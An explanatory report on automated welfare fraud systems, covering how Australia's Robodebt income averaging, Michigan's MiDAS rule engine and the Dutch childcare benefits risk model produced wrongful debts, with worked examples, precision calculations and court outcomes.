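# Automated welfare fraud detection and the fear of being cheated

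## What does an automated welfare fraud system do?

An automated welfare fraud system uses software to find people who receive more in benefits than the law allows. In some systems, the software also decides the case and starts recovering the money. Welfare agencies have always checked claims against other records, such as tax returns and employers' wage reports, but investigators can check only a small share of claims, while software can check them all. Three such systems became notorious because governments used them to pursue large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong.

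Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. Under it, the Department of Human Services demanded repayment from people whose reported earnings looked too low compared with their tax records. *Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for a royal commission, reports that about 433,000 people were issued illegitimate debts totalling A$1.73 billion.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or toeslagenaffaire, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters from the mid-2000s to 2019. DutchNews reported in *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) that the accused included thousands of innocent parents. The entire government resigned in January 2021.

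Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases between late 2013 and August 2015. The system flagged 53,633 cases (Michigan Public, *State review*). In January 2024, a court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 falsely accused people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

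### Fraud, error and overpayment

An overpayment is any benefit paid above what the law allows. Sometimes the cause is fraud, meaning the claimant got the money by deliberate deception. Often the cause is claimant error, such as forgetting to report a new job or misreading a question about income. Sometimes the agency acts late or gets the sum wrong, which British statisticians call official error.

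Britain, though not one of the three cases, estimates the cost of these causes every year by having specialist staff recheck a random sample of claims. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts total overpayments at £9.9 billion for 2025-26, or 3.2% of benefit spending. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the department's breakdown: £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error. Claimants were also underpaid £1.2 billion because of official error, and missed another £3.7 billion through their own errors.

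The fraud figure can include cases where statisticians only suspect intent, whereas a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, as the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains. If a claim ends because the claimant did not send the evidence reviewers asked for, the department assumes fraud and looks again after four months. This year it began to remove that assumption for claimants of Universal Credit (the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work) who came back and proved their circumstances. That change alone reduced the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million.

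Even the line between claimant error and official error is open to dispute, since the same overpayment can count as either, depending on whose job it was to notice it. Since 2018-19 the National Audit Office has objected that the department blames some claimants for not declaring income from other benefits, although the department's own records show what those benefits are. The disputed sum is small, at £62 million in the latest year.

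Whether an overpayment is classed as fraud can matter more to the claimant than the overpayment itself. Michigan added a penalty of two to four times the overpaid sum when it found fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose case the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a further $28,380 as a penalty. Four-fifths of her debt therefore depended on a finding about her intent, which a comparison of records cannot reveal. Two figures may disagree because of a lie, a mistake or an employer's bad bookkeeping, and somebody has to find out which.

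An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024) that flawed legislation had erased the difference between fraud and mistakes. Officials labeled people who had made small mistakes as fraudsters and fined them more heavily.

### The path of a claim

Grant Bauserman left a job at Eaton Aeroquip, a Michigan manufacturer, and drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes what happened to him afterwards, which is a fair guide to how a suspected claim can be handled. The claimant cannot see the early steps.

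An agency receives records from a tax office or from employers and compares them with what the claimant has reported. A discrepancy or a risk score may then flag the claim, which is only a reason to look into it. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent.

The system's design determines whether a person examines a case. A caseworker may phone the employer and resolve the matter in an afternoon, or the software may send a standard questionnaire, wait, and then decide. A legally binding decision that software issues without a person examining the case is called an automated determination. Involving a person may change little, however, if that person follows the same fixed rules as the software, as staff in Michigan did when they decided fraud cases themselves. Two contractors that had worked on MiDAS argued that the people suing them had no case because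 the system had not decided their claims entirely by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the suit because the rules required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered, whether staff or software applied them.

Bauserman received two notices of the decision on December 3, 2014, one stating that he had not been eligible for his benefits and the other that he had intentionally misled the agency or hidden information from it. With penalties and interest, he owed $19,910.

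Recovery and appeal come next, and their order matters a good deal. Bauserman protested in time, through the agency's website. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. On June 16, 2015, with nothing resolved, the agency took his tax refund. It later reviewed the information he had submitted and concluded that he had been eligible all along. On September 30, nearly ten months after the first notices, it declared them void and then returned his money.

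Teddy Broe, who sued alongside him, did not protest at first because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer opened, since he no longer received benefits. The agency took his tax refunds too and rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and ruled in his favor. Both men had a right of appeal and eventually won, but the agency collected the money before it properly reviewed their cases.

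### Three kinds of software

In all three scandals, journalists and politicians often use "the algorithm" to refer to programs that work quite differently and act at different stages of the process.

Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person to find discrepancies. It happens at the start of the process, where it produces flags, and if the agency adds a fixed formula, it also produces a sum of money. Robodebt was a system of this type. It used income averaging, which divides a period's total income equally over its weeks or fortnights as if the person had earned it evenly, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. The arithmetic was simple enough to reproduce with a calculator and the two records. The scheme was unusual because the department treated the result as a debt unless the recipient could refute it.

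A rule engine is used mainly to decide cases. It applies a fixed series of if-then questions, which people have written in advance, and issues the resulting outcome. MiDAS began with data matching, but its distinctive part was a rule engine. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The agency supplied "logic trees" and a contractor coded them. The software could then run a case from the first flag through to the seizure of wages without anyone touching it.

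A learned model uses patterns from past cases instead of rules written by people. Developers give a program past cases and their outcomes, and the program finds which features tended to go with fraud or error. It then gives each new claim a risk score. The model is used at the flagging stage to choose whom to check, and somebody else decides what the person did. It can only be as good as the record of past cases, so if officials picked those cases unfairly, the scores can repeat that unfairness.

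Of the three scandals, only the Dutch one involved a learned model. The tax authority used it to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with high scores. People decided whether to stop a family's benefit or reclaim years of it. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports the remark, "They were not automated decisions," and, "Someone purposefully made that decision." It would therefore be wrong to treat the scandals as stories about artificial intelligence, since even in the Dutch case the model explains who came under suspicion far better than what officials then did to them.

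### Counting the mistakes

Any system that flags claims will make two kinds of mistakes. False positives are people flagged or accused who did nothing wrong, and false negatives are real cases of fraud or overpayment that the system misses. How many of each to expect depends partly on the quality of the software and partly on the base rate, the share of all claimants who have committed fraud or received too much. Precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, matters most to anyone who gets a letter.

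Suppose that a program catches 80% of overpayments and wrongly flags 10% of all other claims. Those two rates are made up, but the base rates are real. The Department for Work and Pensions found that it had overpaid 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims and 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

| Out of 1,000 claims | Universal Credit | Personal Independence Payment |
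|---|---|---|
| Overpaid and flagged | 168 | 24 |
| Overpaid but missed (false negatives) | 42 | 6 |
| Not overpaid but flagged (false positives) | 79 | 97 |
| Not overpaid and not flagged | 711 | 873 |
| Precision | 168 of 247, or 68% | 24 of 121, or 20% |

The program works equally well in both columns. Yet about two in three flags on Universal Credit claims are correct, compared with one in five on disability claims, because there are fewer overpayments to find among disability claims. The overpayments also include honest mistakes. If the agency accused everyone flagged of fraud, it would also be wrong about the people among the 168 or the 24 who had made such mistakes.

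An agency discovers its false positives only by reopening cases, and the error rate it finds depends on which cases it reopens. When Michigan first rechecked some of its fraud findings, 93% turned out to be wrong, Michigan Public reported, and people have since repeated that figure as the error rate of the whole system. A later review covered about 28,000 cases. Of the cases reviewed by May 2017, the agency upheld 52.5% and reversed 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Neither 93% nor 47.5% is the error rate for all 53,633 cases, though either would be alarming for findings of deliberate dishonesty.

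False negatives are even harder to see, because a missed case looks like any other claim until an auditor or a random check finds it. State auditors found that the same Michigan agency also paid out more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

### Who has to prove the debt

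A false positive may do little harm if an investigator must establish a debt before the agency can collect it. Most wrong flags should then be dismissed at review, and the claimant may never hear of them. Under a reversed burden of proof, the claimant must disprove a debt or fraud that the agency has not established, so a wrong flag becomes a debt unless the claimant acts in time.

A reversed burden of proof is harder to identify in welfare than with an ordinary debt, because claimants everywhere have to show that they qualify and report changes in their lives, and no agency could pay benefits without asking for evidence. The agency reverses the burden when it has only a discrepancy and treats a missing or inadequate answer as proof, not when it simply asks for a payslip.

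According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department running Robodebt inferred from its averages that a person had under-reported income, invited the person to disprove this, and demanded repayment from those who could not. The scheme reached back to the 2010-11 tax year, so some people needed proof of what they had earned in a particular fortnight at least five years earlier. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the royal commission's conclusion that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". In Michigan, claimants had 10 days to answer an online questionnaire, or 14 on paper, before silence counted as deliberate fraud.

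### The explanation to be tested

Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired the Dutch inquiry, asked how the state's way of fighting fraud could have turned into a ruthless hunt. One possible answer is that institutions designed their software out of fear of being cheated. On this view, politicians and officials assumed that dishonesty was the most likely reason for any discrepancy, so they built and rewarded systems for catching cheats and recovering money, and hardly at all for leaving honest people alone. There are other good explanations. A government short of money may build a harsh system without fearing anyone. Catherine Holmes, who led the Australian royal commission, wrote of public servants obliging ministers on "a quest for savings", in a preface that APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reproduces. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry blamed budget cuts and badly made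 laws as well as a hardened political climate. Incompetence could also explain a good deal. The case for fear is strongest where officials could have used a fairer design at no great cost but chose one that treated claimants with more suspicion.

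## How did Robodebt create debts that people did not owe?

Robodebt compared two records that could both be correct. Employers told the Australian Taxation Office how much they had paid each worker over the year, while people on benefits told Centrelink, the Department of Human Services' payments service, how much they had earned each fortnight. Benefits depended on when a person earned the money, which the tax record did not show, so Robodebt divided the total evenly across fortnights.

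Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four versions of the scheme under different names, including the Online Compliance Intervention and Employment Income Confirmation. Staff did more of the work in some versions than in others, but all of them used averaging.

### From a year's pay to a debt

Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described the process when he approved the first class-action settlement in the Federal Court of Australia. It ran roughly as follows:

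1. The department obtained the total that each employer had reported paying a person, with the dates of employment.
2. Software averaged that total, dividing by 26 for a full year, and compared the result with what the person had reported.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department wrote to the person, asking for confirmation or an update of the figures by a certain date.
4. If the person did not answer, or could not explain the discrepancy with payslips or bank statements, the software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the averaged income were real, and the department demanded the difference.

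Averaging caused less error when the employer had recorded the true start and end dates of a short job. If the employer had entered the whole financial year instead, averaging spread a few months' wages across all 26 fortnights, making the person appear to have an income in every one.

The version of Robodebt that ran from February 2017 also used an average to help decide who got a letter. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a test case, the department multiplied a person's pay for the year by the share of the year they had spent on benefits. Someone who had been on benefits for three months was therefore expected to have reported a quarter of the year's pay. Anyone who had earned most of that pay before claiming would appear to have under-reported their income.

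### Why the fortnight mattered

The Social Security Act based the benefit on a person's income in each fortnight. As Murphy explained, from July 2010 someone with irregular work could be entitled to a different amount each fortnight, and had to report their earnings fortnightly so that Centrelink could pay the right amount. A person who lost a well-paid job in December could therefore get support in January, regardless of their total income for the year.

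Averaging was inaccurate because it replaced a fortnightly figure with an annual one. Inaccuracy alone would not have made it unlawful, since agencies often have to estimate. The legal problem was that an overpayment counted as a debt "if, and only if" the Act said so, and the relevant section applied only where the person had not been entitled to the money. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) argued that a yearly average could not establish this, because it was evidence about the wrong period. The Act let officials spread income over longer periods in specified circumstances, which suggested that Parliament had not meant to allow it in others. The Act also let the department demand fortnightly figures from employers. These were the applicant's arguments, but the government conceded the main point before the hearing.

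Averaging was accurate for people on a constant wage, but Robodebt treated steady pay as the normal case. The Federal Court's 2021 declaration covers debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax-office data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income and nothing else to support that assumption.

### A simplified example

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 earning nothing and receiving a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The person reports all of this correctly. Under a simplified version of the rules, the first A$100 of earnings in a fortnight does not affect the benefit (the free area), and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents (the taper).

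| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Averaging the A$26,000 on the tax office's record over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight. Of that, A$900 is above the free area, so the benefit apparently should have been A$450 lower. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of A$5,850 (A$450 × 13). The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, raising the demand to A$6,435, even though the person had received exactly what the law allowed. In effect, averaging moved A$13,000 of wages from fortnights when the person claimed nothing to fortnights when wages counted against a benefit.

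Answering honestly did not protect people from being given a false debt. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the scheme averaged the employer's figure when people ignored the letter or failed to explain the discrepancy, and also when they agreed that the figure was right. The person in the example would have had every reason to confirm that A$26,000 was correct.

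Averaging can also make a debt too small. Imagine someone who earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights on benefit, hides all of it, and spends the rest of the year overseas without work or benefits. The true overpayment is again A$5,850. If the employer's record covers the full year, averaging spreads the income to A$500 a fortnight and produces a debt of A$200 × 13 = A$2,600, less than half of what the person owes. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, policy advisers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, recognised in November 2014 that averaged debts might be too low or too high. It is therefore hard to defend the false debts as a necessary result of catching cheats, since the method could also let a cheat keep much of the money.

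Averaging was one of several sources of error. According to excerpts from the royal commission's report, a Centrelink worker who had spoken to a journalist described others in January 2017. The worker said that the system sometimes counted the same income twice because it failed to identify an employer correctly, and that it included income that should not have affected the benefit. The worker also said that staff could not check the system's results against evidence the person or the employer had already supplied.

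### What the 2014 tests measured

Staff at the Department of Human Services tested averaging on old records before the government approved the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes an analysis of hypothetical debts that a project officer sent to a colleague in November 2014. In that analysis, averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases for the 2010-11 financial year. In a December 2014 summary covering 866,857 records from three financial years, averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

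The 94% figure is the share of cases in which the formula produced a debt, though a reader who expected claimants to be dishonest might take it for an excellent detection rate. The department used records it had already matched and found inconsistent, and averaging turns such inconsistencies into debts almost automatically, whatever their cause. Applied to a thousand honest people with the work pattern in the example above, the formula would have a hit rate of 100% and a precision of zero, because it would assign each of them a debt they did not owe.

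To measure the precision, staff would have had to check a sample of these cases against fortnightly figures from employers and count how many of the debts were really owed. If averaging had reproduced people's real earnings, it should have made little difference to the total, so the 13.06% was closer to a warning than a measure of precision. It could also understate the problem, because debts that averaging made too small would partly cancel out those it made too large.

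The royal commission concluded from the results of a 2015 pilot that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they rested on averages. This figure estimates how often the department would lack better evidence and is not based on recalculating individual debts. It is still the more useful of the two numbers, because a method can find an overpayment in 94% of cases and have no sound basis for most of them.

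### How many people had steady pay?

Averaging goes wrong more often when people's earnings vary more. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, examined this variation in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), using government data from 2010-11 to 2018-19, and summarized the results on the policy site Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5% for Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, and for Austudy, which supports students aged 25 or older, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments.

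Small variations in income would hardly change anyone's benefit, but most were large. Of the people whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it was over A$100 a fortnight away from their average, and more than 80% had periods when it was over A$200 away. When a benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of income, an error of A$200 can change a fortnight's benefit by A$100.

Many recipients had no earnings while they were on benefits. Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients made up 75% of the people Robodebt affected, and between 20% and 40% of people on those payments had earnings at the same time. Averaging could still create false debts for the others if they had worked earlier or later in the same year. Such cases were common because people often moved on and off benefits. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015-16, and during the year another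 500,000 joined and 325,000 left.

Whiteford notes that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. Recipients who took these jobs were more likely to have the uneven earnings that averaging misrepresented.

### What officers did before

The department had been matching its records with the tax office's for years. In the past, when the records differed, officers manually reviewed the files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment, about 20,000 a year, according to the royal commission's overview as reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). An officer checked the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to provide more specific pay information.

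Officers did sometimes average recipients' income, but the two commissions differ somewhat on how established the practice was. The royal commission said officers did this in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the average reflected their actual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cites evidence suggesting that the practice was more familiar. In 2014 the department's lawyers and planners seem to have agreed that the risk of inaccurate debts already existed, and that reviews and appeals kept it in check. An internal summary from that October stated that the law permitted averaging, but that current policy was generally to assess wages in the period when people earned or received them.

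The disagreement matters more for judging how much officials should have known than for explaining the false debts. An officer who averages a recipient's income after talking to them has some reason to think their pay was steady. Robodebt averaged income by default, and a person's failure to reply gave no information about how steadily they had worked several years earlier.

Officials had a practical reason for changing the method. According to an email from November 2014, 260,000 people had a discrepancy for 2013-14, but the department had the staff to review only about 30,000 of the riskiest cases that year. The sender proposed calculating debts for the rest automatically, without asking employers to verify anything. The "highest risk" cases would still go through the more careful traditional review, so averaging would be used for people who seemed less likely to owe money.

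The proposal also overlooked that real overpayments would be rarer among the cases not yet reviewed. The royal commission pointed out that the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the overpayments. A larger share of the remaining cases would be innocent discrepancies, so they needed better evidence, if anything, but the department relied on the weakest evidence it had. Victoria Legal Aid estimates that the system let the department raise more than 50 times as many potential debts as before.

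So far, money explains this at least as well as fear does, because checking took staff time and the scheme had to deliver savings. The 10% penalty is harder to explain that way, because to add it the department needed grounds for thinking that the person had broken the law by failing to report income properly. Officials were using the result of a calculation as evidence about a person's conduct. The royal commission found that internal legal advice seemed to assume a failure to report properly whenever averaging produced a debt, which the commission called "an extraordinary assumption".

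### Deanna Amato's debt

Deanna Amato was working at a cafe when she began a full-time course in February 2012. Austaxpolicy quotes her evidence to the royal commission that she had worked full time for the first half of the financial year and then stopped to study. She received Austudy and reported her remaining wages. Her employer's tax record showed A$24,811 for the whole year.

The parties to Amato's case later agreed on an account of what happened next, which the Australian Government Solicitor filed. In February 2018 a compliance officer entered the annual figure into a calculator that divided it by 366 days and multiplied the result by 14, giving A$949.05 a fortnight. Using that figure in place of the income Amato had reported between March and June 2012 produced a debt of A$2,924.28, to which the department added a penalty of A$291.10. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid showed that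 she had received only A$2,882.20 in Austudy over those months, less than the alleged overpayment. The department had included a fortnight for which it had never paid her.

A human officer made this decision under fixed instructions, which required the officer to look through Amato's file for an explanation and try twice to reach her by phone. The officer settled on the debt less than an hour after the second unanswered call. Under the instructions, officers could not use the fortnightly income a person had originally reported unless they could verify it in conversation. Because Amato did not answer, the officer could not use the most relevant figures in her file.

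Amato had moved out of the address on that file in 2014 and, since she no longer received benefits, had no duty to tell Centrelink. The department sent eight letters there, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned this from her accountant the following January. When she complained, staff removed the extra fortnight but kept the average, and told her the overpayment was A$2,504.42.

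Amato sued in June 2019. The next month the department finally used its powers to ask the cafe and her bank for information, and both replied within two weeks. The department then worked out that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others. Her case shows how easily the department could have found the right answer before demanding money, though it is no guide to the typical size of the error, because lawyers choose test cases with clear facts.

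The government conceded the case before the hearing. On November 27, 2019, the Federal Court made orders by consent declaring that the decision-maker could not have been satisfied, on the information available, that Amato owed the debt. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reported that the government also accepted it had been unlawful to add the penalty and take her refund. Just over a week earlier, the government had announced it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

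### Refunds, settlements and harm

The orders settled only Amato's own debt, but her reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of others. The department had twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, the lead applicant in the class action that followed, for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In that case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax-office income.

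Murphy found that about 381,000 of the roughly 433,000 people affected had lost money to the scheme. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million. The royal commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion in debts written off and A$746 million repaid. The government had promised the refunds in 2020, before the case settled. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money.

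These totals count debts that had no legal basis, but some of the 433,000 people had probably been overpaid in at least one fortnight, and the government argued that several of the lead applicants had. Because the government cancelled the averaged debts as a group, the totals do not show how many people had been overpaid or by how much. The class also included about 202,000 people who got nothing from the 2021 settlement, largely because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail. Robodebt therefore did find real overpayments when someone checked actual fortnightly pay.

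The debts did harm well beyond the money demanded. If people still on benefits did not arrange repayment within 28 days, the department withheld part of their payments. It took tax refunds and money in bank accounts from others, and could stop debtors from leaving the country. Many of the 680 group members who objected to the 2021 settlement described shame at being branded welfare cheats, and some had thought about suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt that she said he did not owe. The royal commission knew of a number of suicides among people with alleged debts. It did not attribute each death to a single cause, but it criticized both departments for not reviewing the scheme more widely in response.

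The class action resumed after the royal commission's hearings revealed evidence that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, including how far officials had concealed legal doubts. On June 23, 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). Of this, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of roughly A$3,800 each. According to SBS News, the program cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, well above the debts it had set out to collect.

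Without a change in the law, the compensation might have counted as income and reduced people's benefits. The government introduced an exemption from tax and income testing in September 2026, and the Senate passed it on September 17, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Claimants were due to receive the money before the end of the year.

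## What part did a risk model play in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

From 2013, a risk model helped Dutch officials choose which families' paperwork to examine, though families also came under suspicion in other ways. Unlike Robodebt, which created false debts by getting people's earnings wrong, the Dutch officials often found a real gap in a family's paperwork. They then reclaimed everything the family had received, under a rule that ruined many families and was older than the model.

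### An allowance paid in advance

Dutch parents have been able to claim a childcare allowance since 2005. It covers part of the bill from a daycare center or childminding agency, and parents pay the rest (the parental contribution). The amount depends on income, so the poorest families generally receive the most, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report of the first parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. The tax authority's benefits department ran the scheme.

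Parents entered their details, software calculated an advance, and the department paid it and settled the final amount later. Until 2011 its computer system was so inadequate that staff could check claims only after awarding them, sometimes five years later, when parents had already spent the money on childcare.

Such a scheme will always produce some repayments, because incomes and childcare hours change during the year. This one gave officials no way to make exceptions when the rules caused hardship. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that a department paying so many benefits should operate like a machine.

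### All or nothing

From 2009 the department applied an all-or-nothing rule. If parents had paid only part of their contribution, staff set their allowance for the whole year at zero and reclaimed everything they had received. The department later did the same over administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

In this example, two families have the same childcare bill, and each leaves €200 of its contribution unpaid. The amounts and percentages are made up.

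| | Lower-income family | Higher-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill for the year | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Share covered by the allowance | 90% | 25% |
| Allowance received | €9,000 | €2,500 |
| Contribution due | €1,000 | €7,500 |
| Contribution paid | €800 | €7,300 |
| Repayment if proportionate | €180 | €50 |
| Repayment under all or nothing | €9,000 | €2,500 |

A proportionate rule bases the allowance on the costs actually paid. The provider received €9,800 for the lower-income family's childcare, and 90% of that is €8,820, so the family got €180 too much. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family owes €9,000, which is 50 times as much and over three times what the higher-income family owes for the same mistake. A single missing document could also make several years of allowance repayable.

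The law did not clearly require any of this. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when parents had paid no contribution. He called this strict reading "arguable", but said the department could award a lower amount instead and should judge each case on its merits. The department rejected this fairer option because it believed these parents were committing fraud, which is good evidence that the fear of being cheated helps explain the scandal. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading until October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate repayments that December.

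### Parents treated as a group

Some families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In the summer of 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), or "combined team for tackling facilitators", to pursue people who organized large-scale benefit fraud. The authority had already been checking all the customers of suspect childcare agencies as a group, and the new team's investigations led to more of these checks.

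The department stopped the allowances of a whole group at once, sometimes without warning and partway through the year, before anyone had looked at an individual family. Parents then had to show that their claims were in order, even though the department had, at most, grounds for suspecting the agency. The slightest administrative error could cost them the year's allowance. Parents who objected waited a long time for an answer, and the people who reviewed their objections were not independent of those who had made the first decision.

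According to the team's weekly reports, caseworkers thought it unlikely that parents had acted in good faith or could prove their applications were correct. In 2015 senior officials noted that they should talk to politicians about the "dilemma" of a group approach in which 80% of parents were in the wrong and 20% were not. The item later disappeared from their action list, and the House of Representatives inquiry found no record of what happened to it.

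The inquiry also found no figures behind the 80%. It was a guess at the share of wrongdoers in a suspect group, and someone who believes that four in five parents are cheating will tend to take a missing invoice as confirmation. Even if the guess had been right, officials were accepting that one family in five would lose its allowance despite doing nothing wrong.

The best-known of these investigations was CAF 11. Officials consulted the tax authority's criminal investigators and the public prosecutor, and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency involved. The department had still treated the agency's customers as a group of suspects. The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in 2017. In November 2019 an official advisory committee concluded that the department had shown "institutional bias" in the case.

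A related project deliberately put pressure on parents. In late 2013 the Ministry of Social Affairs set out to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business. One method was to cut off the agencies' income by stopping the allowances of parents whose records contained errors. The project's designers classed these parents as committing fraud, although they also wrote that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets. Parents could therefore lose their allowance over errors that were common across the sector.

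### A label that barred payment plans

Parents who could not repay at once could normally ask for a personal payment plan, with instalments based on what they could afford. After two years they did not have to pay any more instalments, but for another three years the tax authority could deduct any remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds. Parents could not get such a plan if officials thought the debt was probably due to "intent or gross negligence" (opzet/grove schuld).

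Suppose the lower-income family in the example could spare €50 a month. Under a personal plan, it would pay €1,200 of its €9,000 debt over two years, plus whatever the tax authority deducted later. With the label, it would have to repay the full €9,000 in 24 monthly instalments of €375. If it fell behind, the tax authority could take its car or force the sale of its home, and there was generally no time limit on collecting the debt. Debt counseling services could also turn the family away.

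The government later estimated that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received this label between 2012 and 2019. In a random check, it found the label unjustified by present-day standards in 94% of cases. The tax authority could therefore rarely back up an accusation that had very serious consequences. The figure doesn't measure how many of these people were honest, because it includes cases where officials had failed to record their reasons properly or share them with the parents.

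Often the accusation seems to have rested on the size of the debt. An internal memo from February 2016 proposed labeling everyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without any further check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. The House of Representatives inquiry could not establish whether the department carried out this proposal. However, Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that now runs the benefits, has studied how staff handled selected claims. It acknowledged in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) that during some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label.

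A €3,000 threshold would have caught the lower-income family in the example but not the higher-income one, although both had made the same €200 mistake. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the size of a debt mainly reflected how much help a family had needed, so it was poor evidence of anyone's intentions.

### How the model worked

Families could also come under scrutiny through the risk classification model. The department developed it with the consultancy Deloitte, then finished and launched it over a long weekend in April 2013, amid an outcry over benefit fraud. The model covered rent benefit as well as childcare allowance. Until November 2019, the department ran it every month, shortly before paying out, on new applications and changes to existing ones.

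The risk model was a learned model that scored applications on several dozen weighted indicators, such as income and single parenthood. Some of the indicators were discriminatory. Each month, staff checked the applications with the highest scores against the legal requirements and could ask for documents. During the check, new applicants received no money, and people who had reported a change kept getting their old amount. A member of staff then decided what the applicant was entitled to.

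Deloitte pointed out in a 2016 presentation that the department was not retraining the model regularly and that staff did not properly understand its scores. Staff were also using the scores for other checks. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry of 2024 obtained the presentation, but it received training data for only two years, 2014 and 2019, and no results from the model's runs, so it could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

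The department originally wanted the model to find applications that were likely to contain errors, but in practice officials confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. A team that screened tips about fraud added the model's scores to its assessments. CAF investigators used the scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications, but did not use the model to choose their cases. The scores may therefore have made some groups of parents look more suspicious. The department also used them to pick addresses for inspection in joint projects with other public bodies. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that their use in these projects had not directly caused benefits to be cut or stopped.

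The model selected almost 93,000 applications in total, or roughly 1,160 a month. About 67,000 were for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare allowance. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases.

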